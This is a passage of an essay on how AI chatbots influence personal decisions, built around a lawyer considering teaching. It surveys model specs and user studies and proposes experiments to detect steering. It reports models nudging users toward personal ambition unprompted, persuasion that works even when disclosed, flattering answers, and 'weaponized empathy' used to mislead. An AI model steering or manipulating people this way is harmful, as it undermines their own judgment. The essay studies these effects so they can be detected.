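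Designers might still aim at neutrality, even if they can't fully achieve it. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which discusses an earlier version, says that models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". A good reason to avoid this is that a chatbot could influence millions of people, while a friend with the same opinions influences only a few, who have other friends to argue with. But a balanced answer can still hide a choice, because a chatbot that gives the lawyer three points in favour of each career has to decide which points to include.

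Alternatively, the AI could disclose its view. It might say that it leans towards teaching because she sounds happier when she talks about it, and she could then allow for that leaning. But disclosure may not do much good, since Rahman and colleagues cite research in which an AI's persuasion worked even when people knew about it. An AI also can't disclose a leaning that nobody has detected. In their own experiment, the models moved people towards personal ambition without being instructed to favour it.

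A third aim is to influence people only in ways they would later endorse. The Model Spec of October 2026 partly addresses this. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists human agency among the five values, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage telling models to look beyond what a person seems to want at the moment and ask what she might want if she knew more, saw a consequence she had missed or took longer to think. For example, a model can point out that someone might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would decide as her decision.

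Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has similar aims. Under the constitution, relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse that reliance on reflection, and influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing is a warning sign. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, notes that the constitution emphasises character and virtue, while the Model Spec relies more on principles and rules.

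Later endorsement is a useful test for ruling out tricks a person would resent. An AI can't use it to decide which career to favour, because the lawyer would probably be glad of either in ten years. The passage in the Model Spec slightly favours deliberation. That suits an angry email, but someone who has thought about teaching for three years may need a week in a school more than another chance to think. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

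An AI can combine these aims by treating the conclusion and the method differently. It can avoid recommending a career, but it has to suggest a method, so it should be open about which one it is suggesting and why. It could tell the lawyer that reflection takes less time and effort and is better for working out how much good each job does, that a trial would show her more about what the work would be like for her, and that the choice is hers.

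### When people want a verdict

Many people will not want a choice of methods. They want an answer. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, distinguish people who ask an AI to judge or decide for them from people who ask it for help with doing so themselves. The lawyer could put her questions either way:

| What she is doing | Asking an oracle | Asking for help |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding herself | "Why do I dread Mondays?" | "What are some common reasons for dreading Mondays?" |
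| Judging an action | "Would it be selfish to leave my clients?" | "How might different people see my leaving?" |
| Choosing | "Should I become a teacher?" | "How could I find out whether teaching suits me?" |
| Expressing herself | "Write a message telling my parents I'm leaving the law" | "Here is my message to my parents. Can you make it warmer?" |

The researchers used an AI to sort 140,834 messages from 52 Americans who donated their chat histories, which went back as far as December 2022. Among personal questions, the odds that a given person's question was an oracle question rose by about 40 per cent a year, enough to raise a share of 50 per cent to about 58 per cent in one year. Oracle questions did not grow as a share of all messages, partly because people asked the AI to write personal messages for them less often.

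People tended to underestimate how often they used AI as an oracle. When an oracle use was among a person's three most common uses, they had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for other uses. After seeing a report on their own chats, 19 of the 52 people said they wanted to use AI as an oracle less. But while 22 leaned towards an AI that only helps them think, 24 wanted an equal balance of direction and support, and six preferred an AI that told them what to do.

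The chatbot's manner also seems to matter. In a three-week experiment with 1,015 people, oracle questions made up 5.4 per cent of messages to a flattering chatbot, 5.5 per cent to one that contradicted people, and 4.4 per cent to a balanced one. Simply making an AI more argumentative is therefore unlikely to help.

Cheng and colleagues tested two ways to get models to give fewer verdicts. The first was to add a note to the user's question saying that she wanted to work the matter out herself, which reduced the number of verdicts. When the models had to guess the user's goal instead, the large commercial ones assumed that she wanted a fast answer 47 to 58 per cent of the time. The second was to train smaller models on pairs of answers to the same question, one with a verdict and one without, so that they would prefer the one without. This worked about as well as the note.

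Neither remedy has yet been shown to help people think. When 198 people compared answers, they preferred the retrained model's answer 46 per cent of the time. When asked which answer would help them develop their own interpretation, they chose it 53 per cent of the time, which is not clearly different from an even split. The researchers did not test whether the new answers changed what people did or asked next.

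An AI can inform people without giving verdicts. If someone asks whether to do a PhD, giving them facts about PhD programmes doesn't count as a verdict under the researchers' definition. If the lawyer asks what teachers earn, the chatbot should just tell her.

An AI's verdict can even be useful to the lawyer if she treats it like a coin toss. Cheng and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's reactions to a coin toss reflect what they already preferred. She could ask the AI for a one-word answer and notice whether she is relieved. She should ask it not to give reasons, because a fluent argument might create the feeling she is trying to detect.

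### Points of influence when someone deliberates

An AI that gives no verdict still influences which considerations come up. The simplest precaution is for the user to write first, as people did in the Reflecti-Mate study. She then has a record of what mattered to her before the AI said anything, and the AI can label whatever it adds. Rahman and colleagues mention a tool called ExtendAI, which similarly puts its comments into reasoning the user has already written.

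Reflecti-Mate uses the writing to decide what to ask about. It sorts thoughts into internal ones (feelings and personal values), external ones (practical limits and other people's opinions) and experiential ones (past events and lessons from others). Each category gets a score:

score = number of thoughts + number of details added to them

Suppose the lawyer writes five thoughts about money and her colleagues' opinions, with four supporting details. She adds two thoughts about her feelings, with one detail, and one memory of a favourite teacher. The scores are 9, 3 and 1. When Reflecti-Mate next tries to broaden the conversation, it will ask about her past experience, which has the lowest score.

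This assumes that equal coverage is good, and she may disagree. Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026), in *Why This and Not That?*, changed the assistant so that whenever it was about to switch category, it stopped, described the imbalance it had found, and asked the user why it might be there and what to discuss next. Across 232 such moments with 62 people, only 45 per cent of users' choices matched the category the assistant would have picked. Random choices among the three categories would have matched about a third of the time.

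Their reasons varied even when the scores looked alike. In 28 per cent of cases, people had concentrated on one thing because they thought it mattered most. Others blamed guilt or their usual way of thinking, and some had no idea. These explanations may not be accurate, since people readily invent reasons, but an AI that never asks has even less information. Describing an imbalance is also a nudge. Someone who hears that she has said little about her feelings may take it as a criticism. When people carried on, they moved away from their main category about three-quarters of the time, but the researchers had no comparison group with a silent assistant, so it isn't clear how much of this shift the description caused.

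The order of considerations also matters. The lawyer's two imagined cases led her toward a school or a housing charity in one order and back toward the firm in the other. She could go through her considerations twice, reversing the order the second time and using a new chat with the AI's memory switched off.

The AI's choice of words can also change the question. If the lawyer writes that she wants to be "useful" and the chatbot starts calling this "impact", she may begin counting the people she helps, which favours the law. If it says "fulfilment", she may think of her pupils. The AI should use her own word and ask what she means by it.

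Finally, someone has to decide when to stop deliberating. A chatbot doesn't tire or run out of time, and Cheng and colleagues worry that it will keep going over questions that talk can't resolve, such as whether a past decision was right. If the AI decides when she has thought enough, it could stop as soon as she reaches the answer it favours. It is safer for her to set a limit in advance, such as two sessions. The AI can then list the questions that only facts or a trial could answer.

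### Points of influence when someone runs a trial

When an AI proposes a trial, its choice of trial influences the result. A week in a cheerful school and a week in a struggling one could lead the lawyer to opposite conclusions. The AI should offer several trials, including one she may not enjoy, and explain what each leaves out. One should be a change within her present job, perhaps spending two days a month on housing cases. Otherwise she will compare teaching, which is new to her, with the legal work she is used to.

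She should also decide beforehand what would count as success or failure. The AI can save her criteria with a date and show them to her, unedited, before it asks how the trial went.

Choosing what to record is harder, because AI tools tend to rely on whatever a phone can measure. MindScape, a journaling app, uses phone data to generate questions for people to write about. *AutoJournaling* (2024) lists this data as movement, sleep, social interaction, screen use, location and the length of conversations. In *Not All Nudges Land* (2026), MindScape's developers report that undergraduates' well-being improved significantly in an eight-week study. They also explain that the app spreads its questions across topics according to which sensor data is available.

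Better well-being doesn't show that the students learned what they valued. In the lawyer's case, the data would also be incomplete, because her phone could record that she slept an hour less during her term at the school but not that a silent pupil finally spoke. Sensor data are more useful for checking whether people act on what they write. MindScape's developers compared the intentions students wrote in their journals with their later behaviour, and found that intentions to text people were linked to improvement, though only in a small set of entries.

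Other tools interpret the day before the user does. According to *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026), AutoJournaling summarises a continuous series of phone screenshots to infer how the person feels. If the lawyer read such a summary first, she might remember her day as the AI described it. She should rate her hours herself, using questions she chose, and look at the raw ratings before any summary.

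An AI's summary of a person can be consistently biased. The AI studied by Yun and colleagues overestimated how much people valued independence, and some participants deferred to its account of them. Yun and colleagues also warn of "weaponized empathy", in which an AI uses its apparent understanding of a person to mislead them. For example, a company that sells teacher training would have an obvious reason to build an AI that tells everyone their records show a natural talent for teaching.

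An AI can also collect accounts from people who faced the same choice. It should look for lawyers who became teachers and stayed, some who tried teaching and went back to law, and some who considered teaching but never left law. People who write about a career change online may be unusually happy or unusually bitter, so the AI should say where each account comes from and not present a handful as typical.

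Simulated accounts need more care. Future You, a system developed at MIT, lets a young adult chat with an AI version of herself at 60. Users have reported feeling less anxious and more connected to their future selves afterwards. But the AI makes up the older person's memories, using what the user has said about her goals. If the lawyer said she hoped to teach, the AI would probably describe a rewarding career in teaching. That may help her picture the life, but it isn't evidence that she would like it. She could ask for a second version who regretted the move, and treat both as fiction.

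### Two sample conversations

Suppose the lawyer types, "Should I leave the law to teach?" The assistant explains what she could learn from reflecting and from trying out teaching, and asks which she would like to start with. She chooses reflection and limits it to 40 minutes.

The assistant asks her to write down her thoughts before it comments. It then points out that she mentioned her title four times and pupils once, and asks why. She replies that the title is easier to describe. It asks what she would miss about the title on an ordinary Tuesday, and she realises she would mostly miss people asking for her advice. Finally, the assistant offers an idea of its own, which it says she is free to ignore. At a university law clinic, she could both teach students and help tenants.

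After half an hour she types, "Just tell me what to do." The assistant says it can give her a one-word answer, but she should trust that answer no more than a coin toss and notice how she feels when she reads it. It then answers, "Teach." She is relieved, then worries about the mortgage. At 40 minutes the assistant lists her considerations in her own words and adds two questions they can't settle by talking: whether her bank would extend the mortgage, and whether she could stand the noise of a classroom.

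The assistant still influenced her by choosing to count her mentions of the title and by bringing up the law clinic. But she can find both in the transcript and decide what she thinks of them.

A month later, she asks for help planning a trial. The assistant suggests a weekly evening class, a fortnight at a school that struggles to recruit teachers, or a month at the law clinic. It adds that the evening class would involve little marking, and that she would still be new to the job after a fortnight at the school. She picks the fortnight. Before it starts, she writes down a rule for what to do next, and the assistant saves it. She will go on exploring teaching if she rates at least half her hours 4 or more out of 6 for how worthwhile they were, and will drop the idea if she rates fewer than a third that highly.

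She rates 60 hours. The assistant shows her the full list and asks what she notices, and she sees that nearly all the worst hours came after lunch. Then it shows her what she wrote before the trial. She rated 27 of the 60 hours at 4 or more, which is 45 per cent and falls between her two limits. The assistant tells her that the result is inconclusive by her own standard, where one trained to please her might call it "nearly half". It adds that the good hours rose from 10 out of 30 in the first week to 17 out of 30 in the second. She may have been improving at the job, or just getting used to it.

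The assistant suggests a third week at a different school, where she would have the skills but wouldn't know anyone. It also offers her accounts by two former lawyers who gave up teaching and two who stayed. She reads all four and books the third week.

### Checking whether an AI steers people

The lawyer can't tell from one conversation whether the assistant changed her answer, because she doesn't know what she would have concluded without it. Researchers can test whether the assistant changes people's answers by comparing those who use it with those who don't.

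Researchers could first randomly assign people to discuss the same considerations in one of two opposite orders, then compare their decisions. They could use the same approach to test whether the assistant steers people's choice of method, by varying whether it describes reflection or a trial first. If people mostly choose whichever it mentions first, the order is largely determining their choice.

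A rough formula gives the number of people needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference:

people per group ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the average share who choose teaching and *d* is the difference between the groups. Each group would need about 176 people for the 15-point difference between 47 and 62 per cent, and nearly 1,600 for a 5-point difference. An experiment of that second size is large for a university but small for a company with millions of users, provided that the users agree to take part.

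The next check is a *comparison without AI*. The readers in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues don't provide one, because an AI also chose the considerations in the text they read. Researchers could add one group that writes alone for as long as the chat lasts and another that talks to a person.

Researchers also need to question people again some time after the chat, since a shift in priorities may soon fade. They could then show each person which considerations the AI had added and ask whether she still stands by her decision.

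A good assistant can change people's decisions. If it correctly tells the lawyer that her pension is worth less than she thought, she has a good reason to reconsider. But it is worrying if an assistant moves people in the same direction whatever the facts of their case. Researchers could test for this by writing two versions of each dilemma, one with stronger reasons to pursue a personal ambition and one with stronger reasons to put family first. A model that moved people towards ambition in both versions would be steering them.
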